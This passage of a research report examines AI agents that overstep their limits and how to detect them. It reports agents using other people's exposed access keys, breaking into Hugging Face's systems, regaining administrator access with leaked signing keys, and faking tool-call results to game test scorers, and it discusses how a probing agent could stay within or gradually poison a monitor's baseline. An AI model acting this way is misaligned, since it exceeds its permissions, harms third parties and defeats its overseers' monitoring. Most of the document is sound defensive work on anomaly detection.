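Agents sometimes broke rules to get publicly available information. Fortune (2026) reported that researcher Kenneth DeGraff found agents had searched the web for exposed access keys and used them to retrieve crime figures from an FBI statistics site, which publishes such figures anyway. For a defender, an agent's use of someone else's key is a clearer signal than the data it obtained.

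### Whether any agent practised for later use

These incidents include reward-driven probing in training and ordinary lookups, and cases where one agent's findings carried over to another. Deliberate practice for later use is harder to establish. An investigator would have to show that an agent took an unnecessary step in one task to do better in another, and that the first task still ended normally.

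The tests of falsified tool calls come closest to rehearsal. Agents developed the technique, shared it on the board and tried it out on harmless commands. When another agent asked whether it could fake the result that the test's scorer wanted, the agents that had developed it said yes, but advised against doing that yet and suggested trying it on something unimportant first. This counts as practising, and it resembles the SolarWinds trial run.

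These cases differ from hidden rehearsal in purpose and setting. The agents were openly trying to pass the tests they were taking, and some of their experiments crashed their own runs. The tests show that agents will try out a technique before relying on it, but not that they hide such trials inside successful routine work.

During the Hugging Face attack, an agent confirmed that a method for running commands on the company's servers would work but did not run any. Later that day, an agent used the method as part of the same effort. The earlier check could have been a trial run, but it could equally have been caution or an ordinary step in developing an attack.

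On 19 July, work by earlier agents helped agents running on a different internal model regain administrator access. The later agents found and used a signing key and code that the earlier ones had left in a readable part of Artifactory. There is no published evidence that anyone left the material for them, and attackers often leave tools behind because they don't clean up.

Smaller traces are even more ambiguous. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents* describes further messages from agents doing web lookups, including a few dozen that were tests with no other content. Without the rest of the trace, a reader can't tell whether an agent sent an empty message to prepare a channel for later use or to check that it worked before using it a minute afterward.

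Several other explanations fit the record at least as well as deliberate rehearsal. Most of the probing served the agent's current task, even if no user would have approved of it. The file of 8 May was an accident. Some agents acted because other agents told them to. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It then treated the message as permission. An observer who saw only its actions might have inferred a long-term plan that it didn't have.

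Probing may also be a habit learned in training. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) summarises an argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist that training on scores can instil reflexes that appear mainly when a model seems to be taking a graded test. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to expose hidden tests during evaluations, but Nostalgebraist reports that the same model does useful everyday software work without looking for a grader. If that holds generally, probing should be much rarer in a company's ordinary tasks than in training or testing. However, the evidence about everyday work comes from one writer, and an agent doing office work might still meet a task that resembles a test.

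These explanations predict different behavior, which a company could check for in its own logs. Task-driven probing should stop when the agent gets what it needs. A reflex should appear in situations that resemble graded tests, whether or not it helps. Deliberate practice should produce information that the current task never uses but a later one does. To find it, an investigator would have to follow information from the trace where an agent obtained it, through a carry-over store, to the trace where an agent used it. Wijk and colleagues did something similar when they traced board messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so the method is feasible where complete records exist.

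### How disclosure shapes the record

Much of the inside evidence is public because OpenAI chose to release it. The investigators from METR and Redwood knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A company that kept fewer transcripts, or never invited anyone to read them, would have a cleaner public record, but its agents would not necessarily behave better.

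OpenAI's first disclosures were incomplete. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported that the company had known about the wiki well before the public did. Within hours of the Reuters report, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing further sites that OpenAI hadn't mentioned. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for similar fingerprints. Such a search is good at finding more of a known behaviour but tends to miss different ones. The same is true of monitors that OpenAI tuned afterwards to recognise the July activity.

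More published incidents after 16 September 2026 would not by themselves show that agents' behaviour had worsened, because reporting also changed. On that date, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents while introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) described them as the first reports under a new disclosure framework.

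OpenAI's models appear most often in the record, partly because the company has published so much, but the behaviour is not unique to them. A volunteer report listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes MiniMax, GLM and Grok models trying to get past registration and bot checks during public benchmark runs, without any confirmed success. Outsiders could find cases like these only where agents used services that keep public records. They could not observe an agent working inside a company's private network in the same way.

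The incidents that came to light were also easy to notice, because agents overloaded a server, broke into another company or filled public websites with messages. OpenAI has since added reasoning monitors and decoys, which may catch quieter behaviour. But an agent that tried to open a payroll table in one of every hundred invoice tasks, and returned every invoice correctly, would not have set off any of the alarms that exposed the 2026 cases. So the lack of a confirmed case of deliberate rehearsal is only weak evidence that it has not happened.

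## Building a baseline of normal agent behaviour

An agent that opens a payroll table in one of every hundred invoice tasks may be departing from its usual behaviour. Many companies already look for such departures among their staff with user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). This software learns a baseline, a statistical description of normal behaviour, for each account or machine and scores new activity by its distance from that baseline. UEBA doesn't need a description of an attack in advance, so it suits rehearsal, which nobody has yet confirmed. But it measures how unusual an action is, and identifying rehearsal requires knowing whether the task needed the action.

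### From log entries to a risk score

UEBA products differ in their details, but most work through six steps:

1. Collect events from logs, such as logins, file reads, database queries and tool calls.
2. Tie each event to an identity: a person, an account, a machine or an agent.
3. Turn the events into features, such as queries per day, the number of tables opened, the mix of tools, the hours of activity, and actions the identity has never taken before.
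4. Learn how each feature normally varies, both for that identity and for its peer group, a set of identities with similar roles or habits.
5. Score each new event or day by how far it departs from those patterns.
6. Add the scores into a risk total and send the highest totals to an analyst.

Microsoft documents its own product, Microsoft Sentinel, in some detail. Many of Sentinel's features are true-or-false questions about an action, and Microsoft gives each question its own stretch of history:

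| Question about an action | Days of history |
|---|---|
| Is this the account's first use of this resource? | 180 |
| Does the account rarely use this resource? | 10 |
| Do the account's peers rarely use it? | 180 |
| Is this the account's first connection from this country? | 90 |
| Is this the account's first use of this browser? | 30 |
| Is this an unusual burst of similar operations? | 7 |

An analyst can combine signals, for example by searching for actions that are both new to an account and rare among its peers. Microsoft calls this "binary feature stacking". Microsoft Sentinel also gives each activity a score from 0 (ordinary) to 10 (highly abnormal).

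The peer comparison keeps a new employee's first visit to the expenses system from looking suspicious. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* explains that Sentinel ranks up to 20 peers for each user, based on shared security groups, mailing lists and other factors. Small groups count for more, since two people in a five-person group probably have more in common than two people on a company-wide list. Splunk, another security vendor, groups accounts by behaviour and updates the groups daily.

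Two simple formulas show how the scoring step can work. For a count, such as queries per day, a common choice is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Here x is today's value, μ is the baseline average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around that average. If the values follow a bell curve, z will be 3 or more by chance on about one day in 740.

For a single event, such as a query to a particular table, a system can use the event's surprise, or negative log-probability:

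s = −log₂ p

The probability p comes from how often the event occurred in the past. An event that makes up half of an agent's activity scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a thousandth scores about 10 bits.

### One agent-day

Suppose the invoice agent completes 200 tasks a day and makes an average of 12 database queries per task, with a standard deviation of 10. If the tasks are independent, its daily query total averages 2,400, with a standard deviation of about 140 (10 × √200). One day, it queries the payroll table in two of its tasks, which its login permits.

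| Feature | 90-day baseline | This day | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2,400 (standard deviation 140) | 2,402 | z = 0.01 |
| Different tables opened | 6 (standard deviation 1) | 7 | z = 1 |
| Refused queries | 3 (standard deviation 2) | 3 | z = 0 |
| Queries to the payroll table | None | 2 | 17.7 bits for the first |

A table with no past queries would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprise, so a common fix is to add one to the count for every table. With 216,000 past queries and 50 tables in the database, the payroll table, which the agent has never queried, gets a probability of 1 in 216,050 and a surprise of 17.7 bits. A query to the main invoice table, which accounts for 60% of the agent's queries, scores only 0.7 bits.

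Suppose the risk total adds one point for each unit of z above 2, ten points for the first use of a resource and five more if no peer uses it, and that 12 points trigger an alert. The three counts add no points, and the first use of the payroll table adds ten. If no peer uses the table, the total reaches 15 and triggers an alert. If the peer group includes an agent that uses the table to prepare payroll reports, the total stays at ten, which is too low for an alert.

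The volume features are very unlikely to catch this agent. It could add two unnecessary queries to every task, 400 in all, and its daily total would still have a z-score below 3. First use is a much better signal, but under Sentinel's definition, a second visit to the same table within 180 days no longer counts as a first use. That leaves only measures of how common the access is, which are weaker signals.

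Refused requests are also ambiguous. Microsoft notes that failed access attempts in cloud logs could mean badly set permissions or an intruder testing its privileges. Adding up scores is also flawed because it treats the features as independent. An agent that legitimately starts using a new finance system may encounter a new server, table and tool at once, and the sum counts that one change three times.

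### How the method performed on human insiders

DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, funded a test of these methods on real records in a programme called ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales). An unnamed company supplied monitoring data on about 5,500 computer users, who each generated roughly 1,000 events per active day. Every month, a red team (testers who play the attacker) added invented insider activity to the records of real users. The researchers building a detection system called PRODIGAL learned which users' records had been altered only after scoring everyone.

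In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues describe the design and first two months of their study. A retired intelligence officer helped them divide insider activity into five stages. The first two, exploration and experimentation, are close to probing and practising. They scored each user-day, which is everything one person did in one day, and about 0.08% of user-days contained red-team activity.

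In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues ran 40 detectors and combined their rankings without using information about which user-days were malicious. The main results cover 16 months between September 2012 and February 2014, with 54 insertions of 28 scenarios. The combined ranking had an average AUC of 0.85, with monthly values from 0.75 to 0.93. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious user-day ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each month's best single detector did slightly better on average, but which detector was best changed from month to month, and nobody could have picked it in advance.

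Some individual results were strong. In October 2012, the red team inserted activity by two groups of three employees conspiring to steal company secrets. The inserted events made up 0.5–0.6% of each conspirator's activity that month. Out of about 150,000 user-days, the best detector ranked a day from one group 17th and a day from the other 13th, so an analyst working down the list would have reached both groups quickly.

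AUC can be a misleading measure of such a list, though. In September 2012, one detector had an AUC of 0.970 but put only three of the 98 malicious user-days in its top 500, and 72 in its top 5,000. A second detector, which the team had designed to find leaders of small groups stealing secrets, had an AUC of just 0.806 but put 43 in its top 500. It suited the inserted scenario unusually well, ranking part of the activity very high but missing much of the rest. An analyst needs only one good lead per case to start an investigation, so the second detector would have been far more useful.

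Senator and colleagues got their best results by comparing each user's day with that user's other days. The detector with the AUC of 0.970 also depended on features that looked useless by themselves. It learned to tell real user-days from artificial ones that mixed feature values at random, so it could recognise odd combinations of ordinary values. When the researchers removed the 29 features that varied least across all users, its AUC fell to 0.793. If a company building a baseline for an agent records only the obviously important facts, it may therefore miss those that would reveal a strange combination.

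The tests leave open two questions that matter for detecting rehearsal. Nobody knew whether the real employees near the top of the list had done anything wrong, so Goldberg and colleagues could not measure the false-alarm rate. Each insertion also lasted no more than a month. CERT, the Carnegie Mellon University security group that supplied the red team, had found that two-thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month. The tests therefore don't show whether the method would detect slower cases, such as an agent that rehearsed for a year.

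### Synthetic insiders

Most later research has used artificial data, because companies rarely release records of their employees' activity. CERT and the company ExactData made the best-known dataset for the same DARPA programme. It simulates 500 days of logins, emails, web visits and file use at a large organisation, including activity by a few malicious insiders.

Glasser and Lindauer, who made the data, write in *Bridging the Gap* that at best it can confirm that a system detects threats matching their own models of malicious and normal behaviour. For example, it can test whether a detector finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but it can't show whether those users are more likely to be malicious, because the answer depends on what the makers programmed.

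Researchers have often chosen the easier version of the CERT data. In *The Cert Dataset Decade*, Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies that trained models on the data. Nearly half used version 4.2, which has 70 insiders among 1,000 users, and fewer than a quarter used version 6.2, which has five among 4,000. Insiders are therefore 56 times as common in version 4.2. Jurišić and Tomičić conclude that the preference for this version has inflated reported performance. They also found that the choice of features affected results more than model complexity did. Version 6.2 has a weakness too, since with only five insiders, catching one more raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points.

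Results from a newer dataset, ChimeraLog, suggest how much the choice of data matters. Language-model agents generated its logs by playing employees with roles and personalities. Existing detection methods that averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on the CERT data averaged 0.83 on ChimeraLog, according to the project's page, *Dataset and Source Code*. A harder dataset isn't necessarily more realistic, but the drop fits a complaint in Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) that models trained on synthetic data often fail in live networks. Because ChimeraLog's agents imitate people, their logs are no guide to how an invoice agent behaves.

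### Products and proposals for agents

Vendors began adapting user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) to agents in earnest in 2026. Their accounts describe what the products are meant to do but are not evidence that they work. Microsoft withdrew two of Sentinel's anomaly detections in March 2026 because their results were poor.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which was still in private preview in September, analyses agents' traces in two layers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, describes a lightweight statistical check of all traffic, followed by a language model that examines unusual sessions in depth. In one example, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This pattern is unusual even though it may involve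 no error or broken rule.

The system requires operators to record prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry omits by default, so that a reviewer can compare a call with the request behind it. Its weak point for detecting rehearsal is the first layer, which passes only statistically unusual sessions to the language model. The model might well recognise a pointless query to a payroll table, but two extra queries in 2,402 are not unusual enough to reach it.

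Exabeam, a security company, extended its existing user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) product to cover AI agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026), the product profiles request volume, token use, tool calls, web sessions and outbound activity. Exabeam's white paper *Agent Behavior Analytics* recommends giving an agent its own formal account where possible, so that existing models can treat it like an employee. The company was still developing the software to record a custom agent's prompts, reasoning and tool calls.

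*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, by R. Sharif of the UK company CyberSecAI (Sharif, 2026), proposes a common format with signed event records, peer groups certified by a recognised authority, and 24-hour and 90-day baselines for each agent. The baselines include event rates, the variety of tools, the cost per task and the hours of activity. Each event receives a deviation score between 0 and 1, but implementers choose how to weight its parts, so the same score could mean different things in two products. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which is a working document and not a standard, and its first version was set to expire on 17 October 2026. Sharif acknowledges that the method cannot detect an agent whose malicious behaviour always stays within its baseline.

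Security teams disagree about whether they can baseline agent behaviour yet. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a November survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security products. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at setting up and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five said they were very or extremely effective. About three-quarters kept baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half did so for agents. Nobody tested the effectiveness ratings against real detections, so a team whose baseline never raises an alarm might still rate itself highly.

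### Why agents are hard to baseline

Baselining an account means assuming that it represents one actor, but agents often use someone else's login. Suppose an accountant runs 50 queries a day, and every second day an agent using the same login adds 2,400. The account then averages 1,250 queries a day with a standard deviation of 1,200, so an alert set at three standard deviations above the average would trigger only at 4,850. The agent could run 90% more queries without triggering it. The opposite problem arises when an agent uses an access key for one system and a service account for another, as Exabeam describes. Each credential's history then shows only part of the agent's behaviour, and each part may look normal on its own.

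Separate accounts solve much of this, but they do not help if the agent exists only briefly. A security chief quoted by Pogorelec described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Sentinel's questions cover the previous five to 180 days, but a newly created agent has no history, so everything it does counts as a first-time action. The obvious remedy is to attach the history to the agent's role, such as "invoice agent", so that each new copy inherits it. AEBA allows something similar by letting systems exchange signed baselines.

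Comparing an agent with its peers can also help when its history is short, but this works less well for agents than for people. Sharif regards the peer group as an independent reference that one agent's gradual changes cannot easily distort. That is reasonable for employees, who rarely acquire the same bad habit at the same time. But agents running on the same model share weights, so a probing habit that training rewarded would be present in every copy. If all 50 invoice agents occasionally open the payroll table, each one looks normal among its peers. A comparison with agents built on a different model would be more independent, though no test has shown that it would catch such a habit.

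Varied work also makes out-of-place queries harder to detect. An agent that prepares payroll reports as well as invoices might send 5% of its queries to the payroll table, and one more such query during an invoice task scores only 4.3 bits. Keeping a separate baseline for each type of task restores the strong signal, because the system then compares invoice tasks only with other invoice tasks. However, this requires a record of what each task was. It also leaves less history for each baseline, so a task type that comes up twice a month may never have a useful one.

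Even identical tasks can produce different traces. Exabeam warns that two runs of the same workflow may follow completely different sequences of actions, but it gives no measurements. A company can measure the variation itself by running one task 50 times in a test copy of its systems and comparing the spread with the spread across different tasks:

total variance = variance between tasks + average variance between runs of the same task

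If the second part is large, sorting tasks more finely will not make the counts much more sensitive. The set of tables the agent opens may then be a better feature than the number of queries, because an agent can find the right invoice in many ways, but few of them should involve opening payroll tables. Detecting patterns in the order of the steps requires sequence models, which learn which action normally follows another.

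Changes to the model or its instructions can shift every feature overnight. AEBA requires operators to sign a record of each such change, and a sudden shift without a signed record raises an alarm. The signature shows only that somebody authorised the update, so the new behaviour could still be harmful. If a company responds by starting a new baseline, that baseline will treat whatever the new model does as normal, including any habit from training. It is safer to give the old and new models the same set of tasks in a test environment and have someone examine every resource that only the new one touches.

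### When rehearsal becomes part of normal

A baseline reflects all the activity recorded while it was being built, including any that was malicious. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues) points out that insiders who adopt malicious activities gradually can build up a baseline of apparently normal behaviour, which makes them harder to detect. Security researchers call malicious activity in the baseline data contamination, or poisoning when someone puts it there on purpose. PRODIGAL's designers treated all the company's real activity as legitimate because malicious insiders are rare, but that assumption is riskier for agents that share a model.

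If the invoice agent had made two unnecessary payroll queries a day throughout the 90-day learning period, the baseline would include 180 of them, and the surprise of another would fall from 17.7 bits to 10.2. A table that the agent properly consults once a day would score 11.2, so the unnecessary queries would look more ordinary than some necessary ones. A habit present from the agent's first day would have the same effect, even if the agent didn't intend it.

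Contamination can also continue after the learning period, because many baselines keep updating. Sentinel recalculates its baseline from recent history each time it needs one. Suppose an agent starts at 2,400 queries a day and adds five more each day. When a quantity grows by d a day, the average of the previous W days lags behind it by:

lag = d × (W + 1) ÷ 2

With a 90-day window the lag is about 228 queries. That would give a z of 1.6, but the steady growth also widens the spread of values in the window, which lowers z to about 1.2. With a ten-day window z is about 0.2. After a year the agent makes 4,225 queries a day, 76% more than at the start, and its count has never registered as unusual against either baseline. Against a baseline frozen at the start, z would have reached 3 after 84 days. Statistics such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which adds up small excesses over time, suit slow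 drift better than a daily z-score.

The first remedy is therefore to keep a frozen reference period beside the updating baseline. AEBA requires a long-term reference for this purpose and treats a large gap between the two baselines as a warning. If the 90-day reference moves forward every day, however, it also absorbs gradual growth, only more slowly than the 24-hour baseline does. A frozen reference avoids this problem, but it goes out of date when the company adopts a new invoice system and then raises alarms about legitimate work until someone replaces it.

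Freezing the baseline also does nothing about rehearsal that was already under way. To exclude that, a company needs a clean-room baseline. It runs the agent on known tasks in a controlled copy of its systems, and people read the traces and remove any step a task did not need before the software learns from the rest. Without reviewers, the software will learn to treat any habitual probing by the model as normal.

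The test environment can also change what the model does. If Nostalgebraist is right that probing is mainly a reflex in situations that look like graded tests, models will probe more in the test environment than in ordinary work, and reviewers will have more to remove from the baseline. An agent hiding its rehearsal would instead have reason to behave well while people were reviewing its work. It would then first use the payroll table after deployment, which would stand out against the clean baseline. But agents come to use many unfamiliar tables for good reasons, so reviewers would still have to ask what the task had needed before deciding whether to add this one to the baseline.

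## Finding unusual sequences of actions within a task

An agent's daily counts can look normal even when one of the calls behind them makes no sense where it occurs. Suppose the accounts department asks the invoice agent for one customer's third-quarter invoices, and the agent makes five calls:

1. Look up the customer's number.
2. Query the invoice table, which returns eight invoices.
3. Open the page that lists its own login's permissions.
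4. Export the eight invoices.
5. Email the file to the accounts department.

The agent has permission for every call, and the department gets the right file. The third call opens a page that the agent often uses to find out why the database rejected a query. This time, though, the database hadn't rejected any queries, and the page has nothing to do with the invoices.

Suppose that over 90 days the agent made 216,000 queries and the database refused 270 of them. The agent opened the permissions page after 180 of those refusals and at no other time. A baseline that ignores order gives the next visit a surprise of about 10 bits, whatever call came before it. A baseline that uses the previous call gives the visit less than 1 bit if it follows a refusal and 17.7 bits if it follows a successful query. The first query to the payroll table also scored 17.7 bits.

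Whether a sequence of actions is unusual depends on the user's request as well as the order of the actions. If a user had asked what the agent's login can do, opening the page that shows this would have been the whole task.

### Detectors that return a verdict

Researchers usually score sequence detectors with F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of abnormal traces that the detector flags:

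F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.86 has an F1 of 0.88. If half the traces in a test set are abnormal, a detector that flags every trace would still have an F1 of 0.67.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives rules from normal traces. Its software reads a gateway's record of each tool's inputs, outputs and position in the sequence, and doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. It first sorts the tools into levels by the order in which they are normally used. In a simulated clinic, for example, the agent extracts keywords from a patient's symptoms, analyses them, and then consults one or more departments in any order. The software splits each trace into short units, such as "extract, analyse, consult orthopaedics". A language model then summarises the conditions that led to each unit, such as knee or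 arm pain for orthopaedics. The software flags a new trace if it contains a unit that hasn't appeared before or one whose conditions don't hold.

The researchers built test sets for the clinic agent and a purchasing agent, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half of the abnormal traces followed an unfamiliar sequence, and half followed a familiar one with the wrong content. For comparison, the same language models judged the traces without the rules. With DeepSeek-V3, the rules raised F1 from 0.85 to 0.97 for the clinic and from 0.84 to 0.93 for purchasing. The published precision and recall imply that the detector flagged about 3% of normal clinic traces and 7% of normal purchasing traces. In a separate exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 sequences that testers had deliberately disrupted, for instance by making an agent write its report before checking its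 findings.

Contamination is a lasting problem for TraceAegis because new traces can add relations between tools but not remove them. If the normal traces included needless visits to the permissions page, TraceAegis would keep accepting such visits.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network that reads the request along with the steps. The software turns the request and each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. One part of the network compresses the request into 128 numbers, and another reads the steps in order and compresses them into 128 more. Training brings each compressed request close to its own steps and moves it away from the steps of other requests, so a large distance suggests that the steps belong to a different task. The network also has to rebuild the steps from the compressed version, which it does badly when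 a sequence is unlike those it was trained on. The software compares the resulting score with a threshold to decide whether the sequence is unusual.

Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal traces and tested it on 1,000 others, together with 836 traces into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps. The comparison included language models acting as judges and an older statistical method, Isolation Forest, that saw only the average of each trace's steps:

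| Detector | F1 | Time per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 32 ms |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp as judge | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.81 | 892 ms |
| Isolation Forest | 0.53 | Under 1 ms |

Trajectory Guard's F1 of 0.92 is an average of 0.88 on one source of traces and 0.94 on the other. Isolation Forest scored below the roughly 0.63 that flagging every trace would have given, because averaging dilutes a single odd step among the ordinary ones. Both parts of Trajectory Guard's training helped, since training the network only to match traces to requests gave an F1 of 0.82 and training it only to rebuild the steps gave 0.75. F1 fell from 0.96 on traces of two to five steps to 0.87 on traces of eleven or more.

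The speed advantage matters most to a company that wants to stop an agent mid-task. Rehearsal does little immediate harm, so a check after the task may be soon enough. At 603 milliseconds per trace, a judge could check 10,000 traces one after another in about 100 minutes. These judges are also old models for late 2026, and newer ones might well be more accurate.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a model with four billion parameters to detect faulty agent traces. It reads the request and the agent's reasoning, action and result at each step, then judges whether the trace is sound and, if not, gives the number of the first wrong step. To build the training data, the researchers took sound traces from five fields, including programming and web navigation, altered a step in each, and had a language model continue the trace from there. The resulting collection holds 63,484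 traces, half of them corrupted. About a third of the corruptions are inefficiencies, such as loops and detours.

On held-out test traces, TrajAD had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and abnormal traces) of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without the training. It identified the exact wrong step 54% of the time, while none of the four untrained models reached 10%. The researchers also trained a version without any household-robot tasks and tested it on those. Its macro-F1 was 83.1%, almost as high as the 83.8% of the version that had trained on such tasks, but it found the exact wrong step only 38.3% of the time, compared with 52.5%.

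Of everything in these three test sets, TrajAD's detours are the closest to a rehearsal step. However, its main scores combine them with invalid tool inputs, flawed reasoning and tasks that were impossible from the start. The inserted detours were also meant to be useless, whereas a rehearsing agent would choose steps that taught it something.

### Comparing groups of actions

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, leave the verdict to people. Their tool takes traces from two or more groups, such as different models doing the same tasks, and looks for actions that are much more common in one group than in the others. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. It leaves out names of files and projects so that similar actions look alike. The tool turns the summaries into embeddings, places them on a two-dimensional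 map, and calculates for each point:

distinctiveness = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

Reviewers then look at the most distinctive regions, either on the map or through a ranked list.

The researchers tested the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three sets of coding benchmarks. The tool led them to a previously unreported flaw in one benchmark, Commit0. Agents had to rewrite code that the benchmark's makers had removed, but the project's version history still contained the original, and some agents copied it. After the makers closed this loophole, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

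Reviewers following the ranked list would reach the first confirmed case within about four actions in all three sets, compared with averages of 6, 29 and 91 if they chose actions at random. The researchers read for less than ten minutes in each investigation. By contrast, when an agent consulted the version history, a capable model judge called this "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers gave it a report of the exploit.

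These examples came from agents' own behaviour, which makes them more relevant to rehearsal than steps a language model has inserted. But rehearsal could be much rarer than the actions the tool found, which made up 1% to 2% of the group's total in the two sets where random search was slowest. If the invoice agent makes 12 calls per task and adds one needless call in every hundred tasks, the needless calls make up 0.08% of its actions. The researchers warn that very rare behaviour may not form a visible cluster, and that the method loses much of its advantage when every group behaves in the same way. Comparing an agent with its peers has the same weakness.

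The summaries could also remove the evidence. Queries to the payroll table and the invoice table might both become "read rows from a database table". A company using the tool to look for rehearsal would have to keep the names of sensitive resources in the summaries, even though this makes actions from different tasks harder to compare.

### Why test scores can flatter a detector

A detector can do well on a test by learning how researchers built the test. Zavrak (2026) showed this in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, using 605 normal and 3,797 attacked agent sessions from RAS-Eval, a public security benchmark. Detectors that used only tool names and simple facts about each call had an AUC of 0.90 when training and test sessions shared tasks. When every test task was new, their AUC fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because they had largely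 learned which tools went with which task.

Scores fell less for detectors that read the text of the calls and results, from 0.99 to 0.89. But a standard classifier that pooled the text of all the calls, ignoring their order, reached 0.975 on new tasks, while the best network that modelled the links between calls reached 0.917. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) reports a similar result for ordinary software logs, where most of the labelled anomalies may be unrelated to order. Order could still matter for rehearsal, as it does in the permissions-page example, but good scores on these collections are weak evidence that a detector has learned to use it.

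Most of the RAS-Eval attacks changed both what the agent sent to a tool and what the tool returned. Zavrak's network caught 37% of the 57 test sessions in which only what the agent sent had changed, a case closer to an agent making a needless request. The normal sessions came from eight models and the attacked ones from a single model, so a detector could score better by recognising that model's style.

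Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on the same benchmark and reports that it caught 86% of the attacked sessions. The test included no normal sessions, so it can't measure the false positive rate, and a detector that flagged every session would have scored 100%.

A prototype for detecting rare actions shows how misleading the wording of test data can be. An agent that misbehaves only once in a thousand tasks needs a way to choose when, such as turning some text into numbers and comparing the result with a threshold. The prototype is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and its developer trained it to recognise this kind of calculation. The test used 25 pairs of coding and email prompts, with one prompt in each pair calling for the calculation. On pairs not used in training, the probe had an AUC of 0.94.

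A classifier that only counted the words in the prompts scored 0.90. Before running anything, the developer had decided that a score above 0.75 from this classifier would mean the data were unsuitable. Words such as "divide", "hex" and "ascii" were much more common in the prompts that called for the calculation, so the probe may have learned to recognise a topic. On the email tasks alone, the probe scored only 0.83. In one pair, the harmless prompt described a procedure explicitly while the other only hinted at one, and the probe ranked them in the wrong order.

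Artificial anomalies create the same risk. Advani instructed GPT-5 to make the inserted steps logically inconsistent with the rest of the sequence, so the test could not include steps that fit in well. A real rehearsal step might be a plausible detour, such as checking permissions before exporting a file.

A fairer test would give agents real invoice tasks in a copy of the company's systems and instruct half of the agents to learn one extra fact without changing the result. Both halves would need the same model, tasks and request wording, and the detector must not see the extra instruction. Before testing anything more elaborate, the researchers should run a word-count classifier and rebuild the data if it separates the two halves.

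### The task-necessity test

Anomaly detectors measure how unusual a step is. The test suggested earlier for a suspicious call asks instead whether the task would have succeeded without it. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) writes the idea as a difference:

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ without e)

Here τ is the trace, e is one step, and U is the outcome, which can be simply 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the difference is zero, the step was unnecessary for the task.

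One way to test whether a step was necessary is to replay the task without it. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *TrajEvolve* to train agents that waste fewer steps. Their software starts from a successful trace, removes one step and any later steps that are impossible without it, runs the rest in the original environment, and checks whether the task still succeeds. If it does, the software leaves that step out and moves on to the next.

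The software needs to work through the steps in order. In the researchers' example, an agent goes to a cabinet, opens it, goes to the bathroom, returns to the cabinet and takes the clothes. Removing only the return trip makes the task fail, so the trip seems necessary. But if the software first removes the detour to the bathroom, the agent has no need to return.

This kind of replay doesn't work for steps that only gather information. If the software removes the invoice agent's query, the recorded export still names the same eight invoices and the task succeeds, so the query appears unnecessary. Wen and colleagues avoid such errors by counting every information-gathering step as necessary, but that rule would exempt most probing from rehearsal detection.

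The alternative is to withhold the information and let the agent itself carry on. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for search agents by deleting one document from a list of results and replaying the search from that point. However, a live agent may soon act differently for reasons unrelated to the missing information. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed one of a web agent's chosen actions and ran the agent again. The agent's choice at the next step was the same in both runs only 28% of the time.

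Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this variation by repeating each run and adding a placebo. They study failed tasks in a simulated retailer's back office. Their software restores the exact state before a chosen step, substitutes a different action, and lets the agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action, in case the agent would have succeeded on a second try anyway. A necessity test could borrow the design:

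effect of a call = success rate with the call − success rate without it

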